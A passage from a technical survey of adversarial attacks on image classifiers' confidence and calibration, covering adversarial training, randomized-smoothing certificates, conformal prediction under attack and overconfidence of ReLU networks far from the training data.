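Obadinma and colleagues propose compression scaling, which moves all confidences into the top few of the 15 bins. If it used the top three, every prediction would get a confidence between 0.8 and 1. This lowers the ECE of an accurate classifier, just as a constant confidence can. The method also assumes that mistakes still have lower confidences than most correct predictions after the attack. However, the undefended CIFAR-100 ResNet ends up far more confident in its mistakes than in its correct predictions. Compression scaling improves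 average calibration but would not help a reviewer decide which cases to check.

The defences also included three robust CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench, by Gowal, Rebuffi and Pang and their colleagues. The attack raised their ECE from 14–19% to 21–25%. The increase was at most 11 points, compared with 55 for the undefended ResNet-50, even though the attack's budget was larger than the usual 8/255. Obadinma and colleagues still consider these networks unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration, because they are badly calibrated even without an attack. Their accuracy was also only 62% to 69%.

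### The case that adversarial training protects confidence

Adversarial training should give some protection against these attacks because it lowers the worst-case cross-entropy L on an image. This loss limits how confident a mistake can be, as in the bound of Wu, Jang and colleagues. It also limits how far an attacker can lower the confidence of a correct prediction, because the true class keeps a probability of at least exp(−L) everywhere within the budget. On an image with L = 0.2, the confidence stays above 0.81. With L = 1.72, the average loss of the earlier example network with 53% accuracy under attack, the lower bound is only 0.18, so it would allow large changes on many test images.

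Ledda and colleagues make a stronger claim, that adversarially trained networks are robust enough to attacks on uncertainty that no special defence is necessary. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the output. Their theoretical argument has two parts, both based on the two-class analysis that predicts underconfidence:

1. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary. An attacker who cannot push an image across the boundary cannot reach the highest entropy either, so higher robust accuracy limits attacks that lower confidence.
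2. An adversarially trained network starts with higher entropy than a standard one, so an attacker who wants to bring it down to a given low value must change it more.

Neither part limits how far the attacker can move the entropy of a given image. A prediction can become much less certain without reaching the decision boundary, and high starting entropy does not show how hard it is to lower. The second advantage also has a drawback, because a classifier with low confidence on its correct predictions sends too many cases to the reviewer even when no one attacks it.

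Ledda and colleagues attacked the 23 robust networks whose clean calibration appeared earlier, using 150 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ perturbation bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. One attack minimises the cross-entropy with the predicted label, which raises confidence. The other minimises the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, which flattens the output. The difference between the two entropies is the uncertainty span, the range within which an attacker can place the entropy of an image. They argue that the span covers every confidence attack, since the maximum miscalibration and random confidence attacks both combine raising and lowering confidence.

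On CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is ln 10 = 2.30, the mean span ranged from 0.34 for Addepalli's ResNet-18 to 0.92 for a WideResNet-28-10 by Xu and colleagues. Kang's network had a span of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark this value as unreliable because networks with its kind of layer are known to obscure the gradients that attacks use. On ImageNet, where the maximum entropy is 6.91, the spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27. More robust networks tended to have smaller spans, though the correlation was slight.

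The same attacks also change the signed calibration error, which is positive for underconfidence:

| Networks | Confidence lowered | No attack | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 CIFAR-10 networks, mean | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 8 ImageNet networks, mean | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli 2022, ResNet-18 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
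| ImageNet, Wong, ResNet-50 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| ImageNet, Liu, ConvNeXt-L | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Most CIFAR-10 networks remained underconfident even when the attack raised their confidence, which Ledda and colleagues count as robustness to overconfidence attacks. Addepalli's network remained underconfident mainly because it was so underconfident before the attack. Wong's ImageNet network was almost perfectly calibrated without an attack, and the attacker could make it overconfident by 0.28 or underconfident by 0.11. Four of the eight ImageNet networks became overconfident.

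All 23 classifiers were adversarially trained, so these tables cannot show how much adversarial training helped. The paper directly compares adversarially trained and standard networks only on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The mean span on the 21 classes of Pascal-VOC was 2.64 for a standard network (close to the maximum of 3.04) and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. The two networks had different architectures, but this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

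### The case that robust networks remain vulnerable

Emde and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained networks under the same attacks, which increase or decrease the cross-entropy with a chosen label without changing the prediction. Increasing the cross-entropy with the predicted label lowers confidence on every image, and decreasing it raises confidence. Increasing the cross-entropy with the true label lowers confidence on correct predictions and tends to raise it on wrong ones, much like the maximum miscalibration attack.

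The table gives ECE in percent, computed with an equal number of predictions in each bin, for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (ε = 2/255).

| Network | No attack | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered | True-class probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.06 | 5.19 | 11.87 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 20.69 | 11.92 | 25.59 | 23.51 |
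| ImageNet, standard | 3.70 | 23.72 | 25.17 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 9.03 | 0.91 | 13.54 | 11.62 |

On ImageNet, the worst attack raises the adversarially trained network's calibration error from 9.03% to 13.54%, which they cite as evidence that confidence attacks still work on such a network. The standard network's error rises much more, from 3.70% to 47.23%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's error also changes less, by 4.9 points compared with 15.7, but it is higher without any attack than the standard network's error is under the strongest attack.

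An attack that raised the confidence of the adversarially trained ImageNet network cut its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.91%, because the network had been underconfident. An operator monitoring ECE would see an improvement, although the attack may also have raised the confidence of some wrong predictions above a review threshold. Emde and colleagues propose certified calibration, which bounds the calibration error an attacker can cause.

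Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, also argue that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to attacks that lower confidence without changing the predicted class. They introduce one attack that makes the network uncertain between two classes and another, ConfSmooth, that spreads the probability over all classes. Across six architectures and seven datasets, including medical images, their attack outperformed the best earlier one in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and architecture.

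Their defence, underconfidence adversarial training (UAT), uses these attacks to create the training images. On CIFAR-10 it was the most robust method against all the underconfidence attacks they tried. Against ordinary misclassification attacks, it was at least comparable to standard adversarial training and took half as many gradient steps. Cheng and colleagues' inverse adversarial training also protected confidence better than PGD training did. Both results are evidence that ordinary adversarial training leaves room for improvement, but they don't show that it gives no protection.

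### Whether the studies measure the same thing

The studies differ in what the attacker may do and in how they measure the damage:

| Work | Budget | Label must stay the same | Measure | Result for adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledda and colleagues | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | Not enforced | Entropy span, signed calibration error | Mean signed error from 0.19 to 0.28 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.12 to 0.23 on ImageNet |
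| Emde and colleagues | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 2/255 on ImageNet | Yes | ECE with equal-count bins | From 20.69% to 25.59%, and from 9.03% to 13.54% |
| Obadinma and colleagues | 0.05 on CIFAR-100 | Yes | ECE with 15 bins | From 14–19% to 21–25% |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues | Small perturbations that lower confidence | Yes | Comparison with earlier attacks and defences | Stronger attack in 14 of 15 cases |

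Higher confidence does not always mean lower entropy. If a ten-class network gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one class 0.55 and each of the others 0.05, confidence rises, but so does entropy, to 1.68. An attack that maximises entropy may therefore miss the perturbation that lowers confidence most. The attack of Ledda and colleagues raises the probabilities of all the unlikely classes together, while a class-pair attack can use its whole perturbation budget on one rival class. The new attack by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues is a further reason to treat the measured spans as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

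The attack also does not require the predicted label to stay the same, so flattening the output may push some images across the decision boundary and lower accuracy. The signed error is approximately accuracy minus confidence, so a drop in accuracy would partly offset a drop in confidence. This would make Ledda's networks look more resistant to attacks that lower confidence than they are.

Despite these differences, the measurements conflict much less than the conclusions. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training offers protection, yet they report larger shifts than Emde and colleagues, who argue against relying on it. On the three adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50s that Ledda and colleagues tested, which came from Engstrom, Salman and Wong and their colleagues, the attack that lowers confidence increased the signed error by 12 to 14 points. This is more than twice the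 4.5 points that Emde and colleagues present as evidence of vulnerability, although Ledda's attack budget was also twice as large.

The disagreement is mostly about the standard of comparison. Tests by Emde and colleagues and by Obadinma and colleagues both show that adversarially trained networks are much harder to manipulate than standard ones. But an attacker can still shift their calibration error by roughly 5 to 25 points, depending on the network, the budget and the direction, which is too much for a system with a fixed review threshold. Ledda's conclusion that no special defence is necessary is stronger than these figures support. A more useful test would run the same label-preserving attacks on standard, adversarially trained and UAT networks, and count how many correct predictions fall below the threshold and how many mistakes rise above it.

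### Bayesian classifiers

These experiments all use networks with one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian classifier instead averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, and disagreement among those predictions indicates uncertainty from a lack of data. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) cite earlier findings that Bayesian methods do not guarantee resistance to attacks, and design their own attacks on the model's uncertainty.

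The attacker chooses a target distribution over the classes and searches for a small change to the input that brings the prediction, averaged over the possible weights, as close to the target as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy with the target, since the target's entropy is constant. Ledda's two attacks are the special cases with a uniform and a one-hot target. The gradient is a ratio of two averages over the weights, so estimating each average from a few samples gives a biased result. Arce and colleagues correct the bias by combining estimates from different numbers of samples.

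Some attacks on predictive uncertainty reportedly achieve strong results without the true labels that Galil and El-Yaniv's attack needs, but in their basic form they assume full knowledge of the model. Averaging over models does not fully protect against weaker attackers. When Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ResNet-50 and a ViT, underconfidence attacks built with Square against the ViT alone still cut the pair's mean confidence from 0.92 to 0.71 and raised its ECE from 2.8% to 9.1%.

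## Certified bounds on confidence and calibration

An attack shows only how far one search moved a classifier's confidence. A certificate is a proven bound that holds for every perturbation within a given radius. Most certificates concern the predicted label. Bounds on confidence and calibration error came later, and some of the bounds on calibration error are estimated rather than proven.

### Randomized smoothing

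Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. It adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c)

Suppose f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can then change the label of g, where

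R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. Evaluators usually estimate only p_A and replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), or 0.64 in the example.

The proof for two classes works as follows:

1. A perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes cannot change completely.
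2. Among all base classifiers that give "cat" to 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift.
3. For this worst case, the share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). At r = 0.3 it is Φ(1.28 − 0.6) = 0.75.
4. The share stays above one half as long as r is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier could produce the same shares. The shares are estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. With 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote proves only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

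On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each.

The base classifier has to work well on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. Salman and colleagues later applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier, a method called SmoothAdv. In both cases the certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so they guarantee nothing about an adversarially trained network used without smoothing.

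### Why a label certificate does not limit confidence

A vote for "cat" counts the same whether the base classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. In the table, two base classifiers for a two-class problem have the same votes and therefore the same certified radius at σ = 0.5.

| Probability of "cat" on the noisy copies | Votes for "cat" | Certified radius | Mean probability of "cat" |
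|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on 95% of them, 0.49 on 5% | 95% | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 on 95% of them, 0.01 on 5% | 95% | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, found that for Cohen's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the certified radius was almost unrelated to the softmax probability of the predicted class. Some CIFAR-10 images had high probabilities and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low probabilities and large radii.

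The vote share is not a safe substitute for confidence either, because it can be high for a wrong label. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack on a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5. On clean test images, the true class received 66.4% of the votes on average and the strongest wrong class 24.2%. After ℓ2 perturbations of length 5, the true class received 10.7% and the strongest wrong class 82.0%. By Cohen's formula, shares of 66.4% and 82.0% correspond to radii of 0.21 and 0.46, so a wrong prediction on an attacked image can have a larger certified radius than the correct prediction on the clean image.

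Jeong and colleagues train on blends of an image and its attacked version, with labels that move closer to the uniform distribution as the attacked version's share grows. Their method resembles confidence-calibrated adversarial training and raised the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.720 to 0.737.

### Bounds on the smoothed confidence

Kumar and colleagues average the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies instead of counting how many copies are assigned to each class. The average for the predicted class is the smoothed confidence, and the goal is to bound how much a perturbation of length r can change it.

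Their simple bound treats the average as if it were a vote share. If the probability of a class has mean e over the noisy copies, its mean after the perturbation lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r/σ)

The worst case for this bound is a network that gives the class a probability of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Most networks are very different. If a network gave the class a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy, shifting the cloud of copies would not change the average, but with σ = 0.5 the simple bound allows the average to fall below 0.5 at a radius of about 0.06.

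The tighter bound uses the whole distribution of the probabilities:

1. Choose increasing thresholds s₁, …, sₙ, and let pⱼ be the share of noisy copies on which the class has a probability of at least sⱼ.
2. Treat "at least sⱼ" as a yes-or-no vote. After the perturbation, the share of copies that pass is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ), as in Cohen's proof.
3. Build the mean up in steps, where each step counts only for the copies that reach it. With s₀ = 0, the smoothed confidence is at least

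Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ)

Suppose that the predicted class has a probability of 0.6 on half of the noisy copies and 0.9 on the other half. Its mean is 0.75. With thresholds at 0.6 and 0.9, the shares are p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.5, and for σ = 0.5 the two lower bounds are:

| Radius | Simple bound | Bound from the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.569 | 0.693 |
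| 0.50 | 0.372 | 0.648 |
| 1.00 | 0.092 | 0.607 |

In practice the shares are estimates, so Kumar and colleagues subtract a margin from each one. The margin is large enough that all the resulting lower bounds hold at once with a chosen probability. With 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, the margin is 0.006, and the bound at a radius of 0.25 drops from 0.693 to 0.677.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the bound computed from the whole distribution certified many more images at a given confidence than the simple bound did, for instance at a radius of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a certified confidence may not be calibrated.

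### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues, whose attacks on calibration appeared earlier, combine bounds on single images into a bound for a whole test set. They make two assumptions about every image n in the set:

- No perturbation within the radius changes the predicted label.
- The confidence stays between a lower limit lₙ and an upper limit uₙ.

Randomized smoothing can certify both a classifier's predicted label and a range for its confidence. Cohen's radius gives the size of perturbation within which the label cannot change, and Kumar's bounds give the range of the confidence under such perturbations. An attacker limited to that radius can therefore change each confidence only within its certified range.

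The worst Brier score then has a closed form. Emde and colleagues use the version that compares only the confidence with correctness, cₙ (1 or 0). The score is highest when every right prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest:

worst Brier score = (1/N) · Σₙ [cₙ · (1 − lₙ)² + (1 − cₙ) · uₙ²]

The worst ECE is harder to find, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose there are ten bins of equal width and two predictions, one correct and one wrong. The correct prediction can have any confidence from 0.62 to 0.90, and the wrong one any confidence from 0.45 to 0.69.

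| | Worst case for the Brier score | Worst case for ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the right prediction | 0.62 | just above 0.70 |
| Confidence of the wrong prediction | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.310 | 0.283 |
| ECE | 0.155 | 0.495 |

In the middle column, both predictions fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where their errors mostly cancel. Moving the correct prediction into the next bin improves its confidence but more than triples the ECE.

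Emde and colleagues therefore treat the choice of bin as a variable. Let aₙₘ be 1 if prediction n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, and let zₙₘ be the confidence it would have there. The problem is to maximise

(1/N) · Σₘ | Σₙ aₙₘ · (cₙ − zₙₘ) |

subject to three constraints. Each prediction goes into exactly one bin, its confidence lies both in its certified range and in that bin, and it cannot go into a bin that its range does not reach. This is a mixed-integer program, since the a are whole numbers and the z are not. The solver, called ADMM, alternates between simpler subproblems and finishes within minutes. It found larger errors than two other methods, one of which reused the confidences that maximise the Brier score. The differences reached about 0.2 against the other one, gradient ascent on a smooth version of ECE. At large radii all three agreed.

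A search of this kind may miss the true maximum, so Emde and colleagues call its result the approximate certified calibration error. A limit that needs no search follows from the upper bound on ECE derived earlier. Under the two assumptions, the worst ECE is at most

(1/N) · Σₙ [cₙ · (1 − lₙ) + (1 − cₙ) · uₙ]

In the example, this gives 0.535, slightly above the true maximum of 0.495. This value is as reliable as the certified ranges, unlike the solver's value.

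### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues also train against attacks on calibration. They fine-tune a network trained with SmoothAdv for ten epochs. At each step, they perturb the images to maximise either the Brier score or the approximate certified calibration error of the batch, then update the weights to lower the ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, training with attacks on the calibration error was about 3% slower than SmoothAdv.

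The table gives the approximate certified calibration error on CIFAR-10, in percent. For each radius and method, it shows the lowest error among networks whose certified accuracy was within three points of the highest.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | SmoothAdv | Trained on Brier attacks | Trained on calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90 | 9.97 | 10.06 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83 | 27.07 | 27.22 |
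| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30 | 41.32 | 42.16 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36 | 52.13 | 47.08 |

The method helps at larger radii but hardly at all at smaller ones. Part of the gain may come from selection, since each method produced 16 fine-tuned versions of each starting network. However, fine-tuning with SmoothAdv alone did not reach the same calibration, which suggests that the attacks on calibration help. Results were similar on three other small-image datasets, but the improvement on ImageNet was only 1% to 2%.

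The best network could still have a calibration error of 41% at a radius of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10. The figures cover only images whose label the smoothed classifier can certify at the given radius. At a radius of 1.0, this excludes many images, and an attacker may be able to change both the label and the confidence on those.

The worst cases are much higher than the shifts of roughly 5 to 25 points that attacks achieved on adversarially trained networks. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because they use different norms and networks. The certified ranges may also be wider than any real perturbation can produce, since Kumar's bounds allow for the worst network that fits the sampled scores.

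### CalCErt and the limits of a gradient

Smoothing requires thousands of evaluations per image and a network that tolerates noise. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, look for a bound that works on an already trained network. For each confidence bin k, they bound the gap between accuracy and mean confidence under any ℓ2 perturbation of size up to R by a sum of three terms:

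gap under attack ≤ Calₖ + √( ln(2/α) / (2mₖ) ) + Lₖ · R

Calₖ is the gap measured on clean validation images. The middle term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the sampling error from having only mₖ images in the bin, with an error probability α of 0.05. Lₖ is the largest rate at which the confidence of any image in the bin changes with the input. If the clean gap is 0.05, the bin holds 100 images, and Lₖ is 0.3, then for R = 0.1 the bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.03 = 0.216. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is at least Lₖ · R away from the edges of the bin, so that no perturbation moves them into another bin.

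Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image datasets, including tissue, blood cell and X-ray images, using three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18. They attacked the test images with four gradient methods and with random noise, then measured coverage, the share of bins whose measured gap stayed within the bound. Coverage was 0.90 to 0.99 on the eight datasets whose test images resemble the training images. A baseline that uses the gap on noisy or attacked validation images as its bound reached about 0.3 to 0.5. The higher coverage came with a loose bound, which for the two smaller transformers differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. On the other three datasets, which contain organ scans whose test images differ from the training images, coverage was lower, often above 0.6 for the transformers but only 0.23 to 0.57 for the ResNet.

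Two of the three terms lack a proof. Fillioux and colleagues set the rate of change to the length of the confidence gradient at the clean image, which they describe as a first-order approximation. A valid constant would be the largest gradient anywhere within the radius. The difference is greatest for very confident networks, because softmax is almost flat near 1. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 6 on an image, and the gap falls by 50 for each unit of distance in the attack direction:

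- The confidence is 0.998 and its gradient has length 0.12, so the estimated change within a radius of 0.1 is 0.012.
- At a distance of 0.1 the logit gap is actually 1 and the confidence 0.73, a change of 0.27.

The estimate is more than 20 times too small, and it gets worse as the network becomes more overconfident. The method should work better on adversarially trained networks, whose output is smoother, but Fillioux and colleagues did not test any.

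The accuracy term has a different gap, because Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance error from measuring accuracy on a finite sample but not how many predicted labels an attacker can change. For an undefended network, that number can be large. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee on accuracy under attack and call the work exploratory. With α = 0.05, a sound bound should fail in about one bin in twenty, apart from the chance error of the test set, but theirs failed in nearly one in ten under the strongest attacks.

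*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally intensive certificate with a faster substitute and tunes it on held-out clean images. The substitute does not give a strict proof, but the tuning keeps the rate at which it wrongly approves inputs below a chosen level, whatever the perturbation. This guarantee holds on average over images, not for a particular image or class.

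### Guaranteed low confidence near out-of-distribution inputs

On an out-of-distribution input, a useful certificate is an upper limit on confidence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute one with interval bound propagation, which follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value:

1. Replace each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
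2. In each layer, compute the largest possible output by combining positive weights with the upper ends of the incoming intervals and negative weights with the lower ends. Do the reverse for the smallest output. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, ε = 0.1, and weights of 2 and −1, the output lies between 2 · 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 · 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. At the last layer, compute an upper limit Uₖⱼ on the difference between the logits of every pair of classes k and j.
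4. Insert these limits into the softmax formula. The confidence anywhere within ε is at most the largest value of 1 / Σⱼ exp(−Uₖⱼ) over all classes k.

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.97, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9 · exp(−0.97)), or 22.7%. This matches the limit that Bitterwolf and colleagues report for a CIFAR-10 network on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of its classes. The limit holds for every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.01, about 2.6 of the 255 steps in pixel value. A network trained only to be unsure on clean outliers had low confidence on the same photograph, but an attack within this radius made it overconfident.

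The intervals are very wide for ordinary networks because the method lets every neuron take its worst value independently of the others. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the intervals narrow. Their loss is the usual cross-entropy on familiar images plus, on a large set of outliers, log(U²/2 + 1), where U is the largest of the limits Uₖⱼ. The logarithm keeps the enormous values of U early in training from dominating the loss. The outlier set for CIFAR-10 still contained some pictures of the ten classes, and training for low confidence on those pictures would also lower confidence on familiar images. For the network in the chimpanzee example, they therefore apply the worst-case limit only to the 80% of outliers that meet it most easily.

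Defences that certify the predicted label usually reduce accuracy a lot. Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss when certifying low confidence around outliers, probably because a nearly constant output there is easier to learn than a constant correct label around every training image. Adversarial training on outliers also kept confidence low in their example, but without a guarantee. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) keeps the certified limits on confidence near outliers and adds a guarantee that confidence decreases far from the training data.

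### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction replaces the single confidence with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses n held-out calibration images and works with any classifier, calibrated or not:

1. For each calibration image, compute the score 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.
2. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold Q.
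3. For a new image, include every class whose probability is at least 1 − Q.

The guarantee requires that the new image be exchangeable with the calibration images, as if both came from the same shuffled pile. A perturbed image is not. Suppose Q is 0.70, so that the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30, and the image shows a cat:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Deer | Prediction set |
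|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | cat, dog |
| Attack on coverage | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | dog |
| Attack on size | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | cat, dog, deer |

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes how an attack can either push the true label out of the prediction set or leave it in and enlarge the set until it is useless.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, built an attack that enlarges prediction sets without using α or Q. It maximises a smooth count of the classes that score higher than the true one. Any set that contains the true class must also contain all of these, so a higher count enlarges the sets at every level of coverage. They report that it produced larger sets than existing attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet. Their defence trains on the attacked images, using one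 part of the data to set the threshold and the other to shrink the sets.

Gendler and colleagues showed that randomized smoothing can restore the coverage guarantee. By Kumar's simple bound, if the scores are averages over noisy copies, a perturbation of length r can raise the true class's score from Q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q) + r/σ). Using this higher value as the threshold keeps the coverage at 90% for every such perturbation, but it makes the sets larger even on unperturbed inputs. For Q = 0.70 and r/σ = 0.5, the threshold becomes 0.85, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15 instead of 0.30.

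Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration images before computing the threshold. Coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack and falls with the strength of the test-time attack. If both attacks use the same method and strength, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again, so the original guarantee holds. If the test-time strength is unknown, coverage stays near the target over a range of strengths, and a stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards. In their experiments, they treated coverage of 88% to 92% as acceptable for a target of 90%. They used a one-step attack for training, calibration and testing, so an attacker with a stronger method could push coverage below 88%.

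The evidence on adversarial training and set size seems to conflict. Qian and Xing found that adversarially trained networks produced much smaller sets than standard ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that adversarial training makes the sets larger, even on clean images.

The two results are compatible if set size depends on whether the calibration and test images are attacked. Qian and Xing attacked both. An attack on a standard network can leave the true class with a probability near zero on many calibration images, so the threshold must admit nearly every class to reach 90% coverage. An adversarially trained network keeps more probability on the true class and needs fewer labels. Without an attack, the standard network has higher accuracy and more concentrated probabilities, so its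 sets are smaller. An operator who expects few attacks would therefore get larger sets on most inputs by using adversarial training.

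## Confidence on out-of-distribution inputs

A prediction set is useful only if one of the classifier's classes is right. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, none of them is, and the classifier can warn its user only with a low confidence. This raises three questions:

1. Does the classifier have low confidence on OOD inputs?
2. Is its confidence lower on OOD inputs than on familiar images, so that a threshold can separate them?
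3. Do the answers still hold when an attacker perturbs the inputs?

A network can handle OOD inputs well in one respect and badly in another. A network with a confidence of 0.99 on every familiar image and 0.95 on every OOD input is far too confident on the OOD inputs, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the two perfectly. A network with a confidence of 0.30 on everything is suitably unsure about an OOD house number, but its confidence does not distinguish that image from a familiar cat. A third network might have a confidence of 0.99 on familiar images and 0.30 on OOD inputs, but it offers no protection against an attacker if a change of one colour step raises the 0.30 to 0.99.

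Most measurements concern the second and third questions and use AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence (or other score) than a randomly chosen OOD input.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

The best-known result on the first question is a theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. It concerns networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. If we multiply almost any input x by a growing factor α, the confidence of such a network on αx approaches 1. The argument is short:

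1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The points αx form a straight ray. The regions are convex and finite in number, so from some α onwards the ray stays in a single region.
3. In that region, the difference between the logits of two classes is α times a fixed number, plus a constant. Unless two classes have identical weights there, this number is nonzero for almost every x, so one class pulls ahead of all others without limit.
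4. The softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence of 1.

For example, suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 1 at distance 0, where its last region begins. The table compares a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance with one that grows by 0.1, as it might in a smoother network.

| Distance | Confidence, slope 0.5 | Confidence, slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.881 |
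| 50 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Adversarial training can reduce the slope, but the overconfidence still occurs farther from the training data. The theorem follows from the network's form and holds for any weights, so it covers a ReLU network after any kind of training. Adversarial training on small perturbations also constrains the output only within ε of the training images. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the overconfidence either, because dividing the logits by 10 only divides the slope by 10.

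The theorem describes a limit that real images cannot reach, because their pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Two CIFAR-10 images can still be up to 55 apart in the ℓ2 norm, which is 110 times the usual perturbation budget of 0.5. A network could therefore be overconfident on many images outside the regions that adversarial training covers, but the theorem does not predict how confident a given network is on images of house numbers.

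Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy called ACET. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, describe it as ordinary training on familiar images plus a term for a set of outliers. An attack perturbs each outlier to push the output as far from uniform as possible, and the network learns to be unsure about the perturbed outlier too. This lowers confidence around the chosen outliers, but the result is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies far from both sets of images.

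### Detection by confidence after adversarial training

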